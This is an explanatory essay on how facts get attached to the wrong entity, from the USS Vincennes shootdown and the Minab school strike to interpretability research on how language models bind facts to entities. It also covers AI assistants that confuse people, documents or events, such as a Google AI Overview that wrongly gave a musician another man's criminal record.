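Cox tells the story as settled fact and gives the speed as 450 knots. He lists two sources, a history of the conflict by David Crist and Fogarty's report. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report contains no question from the captain about 4474, but it does include both uses of the number. It also shows that an operator had the data for the second 4474 on screen for five seconds during 06:52, when that aircraft was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. This is the best support for Rogers' story, since the operator had little reason to call up a distant friendly aircraft in the middle of a battle unless somebody had asked for it.

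The lack of a recorded question is only weak evidence against the captain. The investigators could not recover what he and his senior officers did at their own consoles, and a spoken question could easily have gone unrecorded in the noise of a gun battle with Iranian boats.

Fogarty did consider whether track numbers had caused confusion. He ruled out what he called a crossover, because 4131 had never stood for two aircraft at once. That is true, but it does not answer Rogers, because the number in question was 4474, which stood for two aircraft one after the other. Checking only whether a label stood for two things at once will always miss this kind of error.

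One difficulty for Rogers' account is that it requires a second mistake. The display for a selected aircraft showed its range, bearing and identity as well as its altitude and speed. The operator would have had to read out the altitude and speed of an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east without noticing that Rogers meant one about 20 miles away in another direction. That is believable in five seconds under that pressure.

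Dotterway tried to test the story with the altitudes that witnesses remembered. She removed those that roughly agreed with the tapes and two others that seemed out of place, then plotted the rest against time. They fell along a descending line, with a correlation of −0.84. Adding the tapes' one reading for 4474 strengthened the correlation to −0.90, and she concluded that the crew had probably been seeing the A-6.

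Her method cannot support that conclusion. The airliner was climbing, so after she removed the memories of a climb, the remaining errors were likely to show a descent whatever their cause. Fogarty attributed one of the most striking memories, an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, to the airliner's fall into the sea. The tapes show it at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Dotterway's evidence on speed is better. Two operators remembered 450 and 445 knots, very close to the jet's 448, while the airliner never went above 385 on the tapes before it was hit. This evidence is only two memories, but Fogarty's explanation covers only the altitude.

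The timing is a stronger objection. The *Vincennes*' system dropped the second 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so even if he looked at the very end of 06:52, the track was gone by about 06:53:45. According to Crowe, the captain first received a report of falling altitude shortly after that, with further reports at 11, 10 and nine miles. Nobody could have been reading those altitudes off the jet's track. The number could explain an earlier remark, since one operator remembered announcing a descent when the contact was between 25 and 20 miles away. He did not give a track number, so his listeners could not check which aircraft he meant. That remark may have started a lasting false belief, but the later reports still need another cause.

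Fogarty suggested an explanation that has had less attention. The tactical information coordinator, the console operator who made most of the reports, may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his own screen. The range in miles was then close to the altitude in thousands of feet. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at about 12,400 feet. Ranges of 12, 11 and 10 miles could therefore be heard as a descent through 12,000, 11,000 and 10,000 feet. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate this mistake would produce. The match does not prove that the mistake happened, and the mistake would not explain the speeds. If it did happen, the figures were for the right aircraft, but its range was taken for its altitude.

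### Would the captain have fired anyway?

Another objection to Rogers, in the U.S. Naval Institute article, is that by his own account he had already announced he would fire at 20 miles when 4474 reappeared, so the number cannot have led him to that decision. This is right about the first decision, but Rogers then let the airliner pass 20 miles without firing and made the final decision more than a minute later. The confusion could have influenced that second decision.

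The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that the investigators had been unable to reconcile those reports with the data. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first one and the decision to fire, and he thought it unlikely that this one piece of information had determined the decision. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Crist, who had reviewed the same evidence two weeks earlier, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

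Crowe also denied that the military code had been critical, because without it the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and an attacker might send a civilian code or none at all. Crist regarded the F-14 report as a positive, authoritative identification that had convinced the air-defence team. Crowe's argument shows that the absence of a military code would not have cleared the airliner, but the reported code could still have made a difference. Fogarty listed it among the main grounds for the captain's decision.

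Rogers, the captain, also received correct information, but he still shot down the flight. An officer standing near him saw the aircraft slowly climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat computer, which had the correct altitude and code filed under the right aircraft. The later discussion of overseers covers why the wrong reports carried more weight.

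### Mistaken shootdowns with only one object

A mistaken shootdown can also happen without misbinding. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft's flight path as that of a missile that homes in on radar, and had received no IFF reply. In April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking the jet for a ballistic missile. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, according to the Navy's investigation. Both aviators survived. In the officials' accounts, each aircraft was misclassified, but none was given another object's code or altitude.

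The two errors need different remedies. A missing IFF reply calls for a more reliable transponder or a better way of querying it, but Flight 655's transponder worked perfectly, and a better one would not have stopped another aircraft's reply from being entered in its file. Sometimes the public account has too little detail to show which error occurred. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, US Central Command at first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. That statement describes the result, but classifying the error would also require knowing what the defenders thought they were firing at and where their evidence had come from.

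### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval base. American intelligence still listed the site as military, although it had been a school for years.

The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the main findings. Commercial satellite images had long shown changes to the site, including brightly coloured walls and a football pitch by 2018. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The old description therefore stayed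 in the main database, where people choosing targets would find it. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both that database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the agency did not directly address the flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and in May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180 deaths. A letter to the Pentagon that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released in July cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Bloomberg's September figure was at least 123 children, according to a partisan newsletter, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike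 on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths.

Minab is a case of stale reference, but it fits the definition of misbinding less neatly than track 4474 does. On the *Vincennes*, a track number passed from one aircraft to another, whereas in Minab the coordinates stayed the same and what stood there changed. Whether this counts as attaching a fact to the wrong entity depends on what counts as the entity. If it is the building, the database had the right entity with an attribute that was no longer true, which is closer to ordinary outdated information. If the naval facility and the school are two entities, the record for the facility had come to point to the school. People who choose targets have good reason to take the second view, because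 they mean to strike a military facility and use coordinates only to find it.

Old data was not the only problem, because an analyst had noted the correct fact about the correct place in a separate record that nobody had linked to the main one. This is the reverse of a merge, like the duplicate entry for the *Corvina*. One record listed the site's coordinates as a military target, and the other identified the site as a school. Reading the main record more carefully would not have helped, because nothing in it pointed to the note.

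A check on the missiles' accuracy would not have found the error either, because the error was in the description of the target. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which cover questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. Those stages indicated that the United States was responsible, according to three sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Errors in describing a target are a matter for a review of the intelligence, but Cohen's sources said that months later leaders had still not ordered the standard review.

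### What part did AI play?

Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff find and choose targets. In March, Semafor cited sources who blamed people rather than AI for the strike. But according to 凤凰网's summary of the September account, the Pentagon's investigators listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with intelligence failures and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

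The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the old record, and people failed to connect the correction to it. Software that repeats such a record has not itself attached a fact to the wrong object, and neither has a model that summarises a radio call filed under the wrong ship. But according to the September account, some staff treated the software as a check on the record, although the company that made it did not accept that job. An error in an old database could then reach a commander looking as if a modern system had checked it, when nobody had made that system responsible for finding the error.

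Maven's role is still disputed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, which is more than passing on a label. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both accounts can be true, since a person can approve a recommendation without learning what it was based on. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so the claims about Maven came from officials speaking to reporters, and outsiders could not check them against the system's records. Readers of the *Vincennes* inquiry, which appeared within weeks of the shootdown, could compare what operators remembered with what the tapes recorded.

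In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command had since tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some staff had wrongly assumed that Maven was already doing something like this verification. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. This would at least check what is at the coordinates now, without depending on somebody finding a 2019 note in another system. It would help only with places that the public map describes correctly.

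## How does a language model keep facts attached to the right entity, and how does it fail?

Aboard the *Vincennes* and in the records on Minab, facts were already attached to the wrong entity before anyone summarised them. A language model can also make this error when the text it reads attaches every fact to the right name. Much of what researchers know about how models track which fact belongs to which entity comes from altering a model's internal state in the middle of a task and observing which wrong answer it gives.

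### The parts of a transformer involved

Today's main language models are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, usually several dozen, and each layer adds to the numbers in each list. The running total for a token is its *residual stream*, and its numbers are part of the model's *activations*. After a few layers, the numbers for the token "Bob" can represent more than the name, such as the fact that Bob is the second person in the text.

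*Attention* moves information between tokens. The model computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and copies information mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. Besides the current token, it uses only earlier ones, so the residual stream at "Bob" contains no information from the text that follows. The model predicts its next word from the residual stream of the last token, so anything it needs to answer "Which city does Bob live in?" has to reach that position.

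Researchers use *patching* to find out what some of these numbers do. They run the model on two different texts and copy the activations at one token and layer from one run into the same place in the other. If the answer changes, the patched numbers helped to determine it, and the new answer shows what they encoded. An intervention such as patching is needed to show that the model uses a piece of information, because a probe can only show that the information is present in the activations.

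### Links in the prompt and links from training

Feng and Steinhardt infer that a language model must keep links given in the prompt in a different place from links learned in training. Facts recalled from training, such as the capital of France, are in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. A link that exists only in the prompt, such as where Alice lives, has to be in the activations.

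The experiments described here all concern links between facts and entities in the prompt. The biography of "Dick Hanley", which merged two men, was a different kind of failure. The model wrote it from what it had learned in training, so the prompt had no list that ordered the two men and no passage about them to draw on. Results about list order therefore don't predict how often a model merges people who share a name. If the prompt included a page about the right Hanley, the model could read the facts instead of recalling them, though it could still fill a gap in the page with something it had learned about the other man.

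### Binding IDs

In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model marks each pair in a text with an abstract tag, which they called a *binding ID*. If Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, then "Alice" and "France" share one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. They also proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the word's own representation. For entity *e* and attribute *a* in pair number *k*, the activations would be

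entity: *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)  attribute: *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

where *f* and *g* represent the words, and *b* and *c* represent the tag.

If this is right, exchanging the tags while leaving the words alone should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one pair and subtracted it from the other. These are the accuracies for LLaMA, an open model, in its version with 30 billion parameters:

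| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging one set of tags left both people and both countries intact, but the model almost always paired each person with the other's country. Exchanging both sets made the tags match again and restored the right answers. Random vectors in place of the tags left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so general disturbance to the model did not cause the wrong pairings.

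Feng and Steinhardt also altered the signals for word position so that the two people appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the tag is not a word's position in the text. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. The model was worse at distinguishing tags that were close together.

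Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that language models keep facts attached to the right entity in large part by tracking the order in which the text mentions them. They gave models lists of seven objects and the boxes that held them, starting with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in order of mention. When the researchers shifted the activations for Box Z one step along that direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. After two steps, it answered the map.

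The third step still gave the map, and the fourth gave the string, so the model never answered "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a stretch of a continuous line, so a step of fixed size can stay within one stretch or skip another. This suggests that a small accidental error in the order signal would make the model pick a neighbouring pair more often than a distant one.

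### Three ways to find the same answer

These early experiments used short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to twenty groups of entities and found that order of mention was not enough to explain the answers. They identified three mechanisms that normally work together:

- The *positional* mechanism finds the group by its place in the list and takes the answer from there.
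- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the word in the question, such as a person's name, and takes what is bound to it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention only reaches earlier words. Suppose a model reads "Tim loves tea" and then the question "Who loves tea?" When it processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so it can't mark Tim as the person who loves tea. Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the later word "tea". When it reaches "tea" in the question, it retrieves that pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

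In an ordinary text all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which they would disagree. The original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They saved the activations at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched them into the run on the original text. The new answer then depends on what those activations carried over:

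| What carries over | Mechanism | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| "the second pair" | positional | jam |
| "Ann" | lexical | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | reflexive | pie |
| nothing relevant | none | tea |

Because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, the patch might have copied the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing Ann's pie to cod, which appears nowhere in the original text. If the patch contained the answer, the patched model would have answered "cod", but it did so only when they patched one layer later, after retrieval. The activations at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

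### The middle of the list

With twenty groups, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the patched model's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the entry that the positional mechanism pointed to, becoming rarer with distance from it.

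The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks, which covered subjects from musical instruments to chemistry experiments.

They then tried to reproduce the answers with a formula. Each entry *i* in the list gets a score

*Y*(*i*) = positional bell curve centred on *P* + lexical bonus if *i* = *L* + reflexive bonus if *i* = *R*

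where *P*, *L* and *R* are the entries that the three mechanisms point to, and exponentials convert the scores to probabilities. The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. For Gemma-2-2b, a small model, on a task about musicians, the formula's probabilities agreed with the model's at about 95% on a standard measure of similarity. A version with only an exact position scored 44%, below the 50% for spreading the probability evenly over the list. Keeping all three mechanisms but replacing the bell curve with a single exact position scored 85%, so the blur is part of the explanation.

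The 95% figure measures how well the formula predicts the model's answers after patching, when the three mechanisms point to different entries, not how often the model was right. In one set of unpatched runs, the small Gemma model answered 98% of questions correctly, because the name and the pointer correct for a vague position.

To see how much that correction matters, suppose a harbour report lists twenty ships and the question is about the tenth. In this invented example, position alone gives the tenth ship a score of 4.0 and each neighbour 3.5, and matching the name adds 4.0 to the tenth. The tenth ship is then about 90 (e^4.5) times as likely to be picked as either neighbour, compared with about 1.6 (e^0.5) times without the name match.

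For a summary of many similar items, this predicts that misbound facts will come mostly from neighbouring entries, and that errors will be more common for entries in the middle than for those at either end. If the fire is aboard the tenth ship, a model that answers wrongly should tend to name the ninth or the eleventh. Errors should also be more likely when a question gives the model no name to match, as in "the tanker after the *Halden*". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the entries that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to, the models relied on position instead, and their answers were spread around the correct position.

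These are still predictions, because the experiments used single questions about templated lists, and summarizing is a much more complex task. The best hint from ordinary errors is the earlier test with photographs, in which misbound answers came from adjacent objects only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

Models seem to have more trouble keeping facts attached to the right entity in longer texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups until the text was 10,000 tokens longer. The lexical mechanism weakened, and position became almost useless for groups in the first half of the list, except the first one. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts, a problem other researchers had already documented.

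### How this resembles two aircraft flying close together

The bell curve means that a model locates entries in the middle of a list with some error, much as radar locates aircraft. The risk of confusing two entries depends on how far apart they are relative to that error, so a model can easily confuse the tenth and eleventh ships when its estimate of position is off by an entry or two.

However, distance in a list is only order of mention, so an editor can separate two easily confused ships by moving one down the page, while a controller who sees two aircraft in close formation has no such option. A prompt also usually contains the exact names, and therefore the information needed to avoid the error, which the radar echoes in the earlier example lacked.

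The errors also last for different lengths of time. After a swap, a tracker continues from the wrong track, while a language model seems to go back to the text for each question. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a probe distinguished an entity's own colours from another entity's only slightly better than chance comparisons, and that small advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The study concludes that models re-read a link from its source when they need it, rather than keep it in a fixed slot. A wrong answer to one question therefore leaves the source intact for the next. But if the model writes the error into its own report, the false sentence becomes part of the text, and later answers could draw on it.

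### Two facts in one sentence

A model may also confuse neighbouring entities because information about one remains in the activations for the next. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found this when they gave the open model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters. On the words describing Bob, a probe could read both Bob's trait and that of Alice, who came just before him. The model stored the two traits in different forms, one for the current entity and one for the previous entity. The same arrangement appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters.

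The leftover information was mostly harmless. Patching it changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on questions such as which character was tall. The model answered those using the earlier words that described the character.

This arrangement can cause errors when one word has to be linked to two entities. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here Bob prepares drinks, but Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models often got such questions wrong. A model could score 75% by keeping one of the two links at each word and guessing the other, so even that score would be weak evidence of understanding. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered most of the questions correctly.

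Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, which is useful to know when writing records that an assistant will read. "The *Halden* requested and the *Corvina* declined a pilot" is harder for a model than two short sentences stating the same facts.

In longer passages, an entity usually has several attributes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that models then use something like a table, with one index for the entity and another for the relation, such as where a thing was made. Changing the activations that hold these indices changed the answers. Using the wrong entity index would give the *Halden* the *Corvina*'s cargo, which is a misbinding. With the wrong relation index, the model would give the *Halden*'s destination instead of its cargo.

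### When the facts change partway through

Facts can also change partway through a text. Suppose a text puts a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then tells the reader to swap the contents. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that four Gemma and Llama models keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when a question about a box arrives. Asked about Box R, the model works out that R now stands for S's old contents, then looks up "sock" where the text first mentioned it. In one Gemma model, 38 of its 672 attention units were enough to do this with 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

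In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with seven boxes and several changes. At the end of the text, probes could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question asked about (chance was 50%). Probes for the location of every object at the same point were less than 30% accurate (chance was about 12%). The model had the information it needed about one box but no complete record of the others.

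This shortcut can attach a change to the wrong entity. Tang and colleagues found that when a text removes an object from a box, the models mark the object as removed without properly recording which box it came from. They predicted that removing a pill from Box 0 would make a model treat another pill, in Box 3, as removed too. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Similarly, if a harbour log said that the *Halden* no longer needed a pilot, a model could also drop the pilot from the *Corvina*'s entry.

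When the text described removing an object from one box and later putting it in another, the larger model lost track of the object in only 1% of cases, compared with 62% for the smaller model. But when the text included an instruction to remove a hat from a box that had never held it, the larger model still lost track of the hat in its real box 49% of the time.

Repeated updates cause a different error, in which the model gives an outdated value for the right entity. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B a variable whose value changed many times and asked for the current value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable and two came from elsewhere in the text. In dialogues about people's preferences, outdated values and values from elsewhere in the text were about equally common, at roughly 16% each, when the text updated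 another preference just before the question and did not repeat the old value.

Guo and colleagues explain the old values by competition for attention, and probes could still recover the current value in many of these cases. In their simplified model, the chance of copying a value is

*P*(current) = e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₖ)

where *s* is the attention score of the current value and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are those of the *k* old ones. Suppose the current value scores 2 points higher than every old one. With one old value, its probability is 88%. With 64 old values it is 10%, although nothing about the current value has changed.

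Studies differ on which old values models tend to give by mistake. Guo and colleagues found that models favoured recent ones. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found the same when there were few updates, but with more updates the errors spread to much earlier values, including the first few. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models and found that in every one, early values interfered with later ones more than later values interfered with early ones. People usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty. The number of updates may explain part of the disagreement, but the tests also differ in design.

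Repeating an old value can lead a model to answer with it, even when the text says the value is out of date. When Guo and colleagues moved a sentence that said a value was out of date closer to the question, and changed nothing else, Qwen's rate of answering with the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values with the sentence in either position.

### Do the strongest models still make these errors?

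The patching results above all come from open models, many of them small or old. Some small models can hold only a few pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model could hold before its recall fell halfway from its single-pair score to chance. Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for those with newer methods. Larger models did not always hold more pairs, since one older family stayed between 3 and 6 across a 29-fold increase in size. These figures depend on the test, which put a block of meaningless tokens between the list and the question.

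The strongest models do far better at finding one item among several like it. In OpenAI's test of this ability, a model must retrieve one particular instance of a repeated request from a long conversation, according to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. GPT-5 scored 95.2% with two such instances in conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with eight instances in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in up to a million. The 100% score suggests that the blurred sense of position in small models no longer limits the best ones in conversations of up to about half a million tokens.

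Simple updates have also become easy. When the prompt contained 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated one for 32 of 36 questions, even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also gave four recent reasoning models purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints kept changing. Some replies were cut off or unusable, but every usable answer based on the full history was the best available choice.

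The same study did find a task that two strong models failed more than half the time. The models read logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, then had to say what was in one slot at the end. Some operations did not count because they had been aborted or were only test runs. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 wrongly, and ran out of space on the other nine.

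Guo and colleagues present these errors as cases of an old value overriding the current one, because each of Opus's wrong answers in this test named an item that had once been in the slot. This is weak evidence, since with only 16 items moving around for so long, nearly every item will have been in nearly every slot, and almost any wrong answer would also name an item that had once been there. One of the failures they publish looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Opus traced an item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then misread one operation and followed the wrong item from there.

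If that log is typical, a full trace takes about 280 moves. Getting 18 of 31 finished answers right would then imply about one slip in every 500 moves, if slips are independent. That rate is low, but a single slip is enough to attach the wrong parcel to the slot.

Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots. An assistant that reports from a long log is therefore much less likely to make mistakes if ordinary software first works out the current state and the model only has to read it.

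## How often do AI assistants pick the wrong person, document or event?

In most of the experiments on binding, the prompt gave every fact under the right name, but a search assistant also has to work out which web pages are about the same person. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Members of the community had read false claims about him in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google often places above its search results. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), the summary falsely gave him a criminal record for internet luring and sexual assault, along with a 20-year listing as a sex offender.

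Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reported that MacIsaac said he later learned the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada, which makes the error a merge. The news accounts, including CKOM and The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), agree that the two men had the same surname, but none reports a shared first name. National Post places the other man in Newfoundland. This looks like a cruder mistake than the biography of "Dick Hanley", which merged two men with the same full name. If MacIsaac and the other man had different first names, comparing full names would have kept their records apart.

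A Google spokesperson did not explain the error, saying publicly only that the company learns from cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". So it is unclear whether the software collected pages about the wrong man or a model confused two men while writing from pages about both.

The First Nation apologised publicly to MacIsaac. In February 2026 he sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million, alleging defamation and a defective design. Canadian law gives considerable protection to people who merely link to a defamatory page. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, told National Post that Google would struggle to use that defence because an AI Overview is a summary that Google itself publishes. MacIsaac filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July without giving a reason, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley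 MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026), so no court will decide the point in this case.

By May, after international press coverage, a Google search for the other man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The warning covers one pair of names, and MacIsaac argued that the larger question was whether Google had prevented the same thing from happening to "Joe Smith", who has no public profile. He also speculated that the misinformation might have led to the cancellation of an earlier concert in Mexico. Cases become public only when the victim finds out what somebody else read, so known cases undercount the total by an unknown amount.

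### What the broadcasters' study measured

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined how assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers to 30 common questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers were rated by 271 journalists who didn't know which assistant had written which. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

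None of these figures is a rate of wrong entities. The journalists scored each answer on broad criteria, such as accuracy and sourcing, and described the particular faults in their own words. The companion guide, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the faults into finer categories but doesn't count them. Misbindings also turn up under several of its headings:

| What the assistant got wrong | Category in the toolkit |
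|---|---|
| Described the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as a renaming of the Persian Gulf | Entities and relations |
| Gave a quote by the Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko to President Zelensky | Speaker attribution |
| Named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him | Out-of-date information |
| Credited a climate researcher's conclusion to the broadcaster ZDF | Attribution of opinion |
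| Gave the number of British bird flu cases as the number for the UK and Europe | Scope or generalization |

In the second error, the cited article named the right speaker, so the mistake arose between the source and the answer. The third is an outdated reference, because the title had passed from one man to another. Adding up these categories would not give a rate of wrong-entity errors either, because they also contain errors of other kinds. For example, "Entities and relations", the most promising category, includes a claim that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. He had been prime minister for four of those years, so the answer was wrong about his job, not his identity.

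The 31% figure for sourcing problems also combines wrong-document errors with other faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. That answer cited the wrong document, but the figure includes answers with no sources at all.

The accuracy score does set a loose upper limit. If a fifth of the answers had a significant fault in their facts or quotations, then at most a fifth contained a serious error, noticed by the journalists, in which a fact or quotation was attached to the wrong entity. The true share could be far smaller. The questions also gave the assistants few chances to confuse two people. For example, one was about the resignation of Justin Trudeau, who is unlikely to be mistaken for a namesake, and another was about how many countries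 are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The study is also a poor guide to the MacIsaac error because it left out AI Overviews. The EBU and BBC considered including them, but Google often showed none for their questions. The models tested are now old, and they were already improving. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

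### A rate needs a denominator

Suppose a hospital's assistant writes 1,000 patient summaries with 20 facts in each, and ten of the summaries contain one fact about another patient. The error rate is 0.05% of facts, or 1% of summaries. If only 50 of the patients have a name similar to another patient's, and all ten errors fall among them, then 20% of those patients' summaries contain an error.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how many summaries will be wrong, while a doctor treating one of two patients called Maria Santos needs the last figure. The rate in the broadcasters' study is closest to the second kind because it counts whole answers to ordinary questions. The test with photographs of similar objects, described earlier, gave a rate of the third kind because every photograph contained objects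 that could be confused. Based on the figures given there, misbindings made up about 6% of all Gemini's answers and about 10% of Qwen's.

### Right tool, wrong target

In June 2026 Suresh Babu and Indukuri published a test of the third kind for agents, which are assistants that act through software tools instead of only writing text. Their definition separates two choices that an agent has to make. Let *t* be the tool it uses and *e* the entity it uses the tool on, and let *t*\* and *e*\* be the ones the user intended. Then

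binding failure = 1 if *t* = *t*\* and *e* ≠ *e*\*, and 0 otherwise

An agent that moves the wrong meeting has made a binding failure, which is different from using the wrong tool, such as deleting a meeting instead of moving it. Most of these binding failures are wrong picks, in the terms used here. Unlike with a misbound sentence in a report, the agent has already acted by the time anyone can read about the mistake.

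Many instructions refer to more than one entity. To carry out "Send Alex the latest launch document", an assistant must pick the right person and the right file, and the action fails if either is wrong. If an assistant gets each reference right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both right about 90% of the time. With five references, it will get all of them right about 77% of the time.

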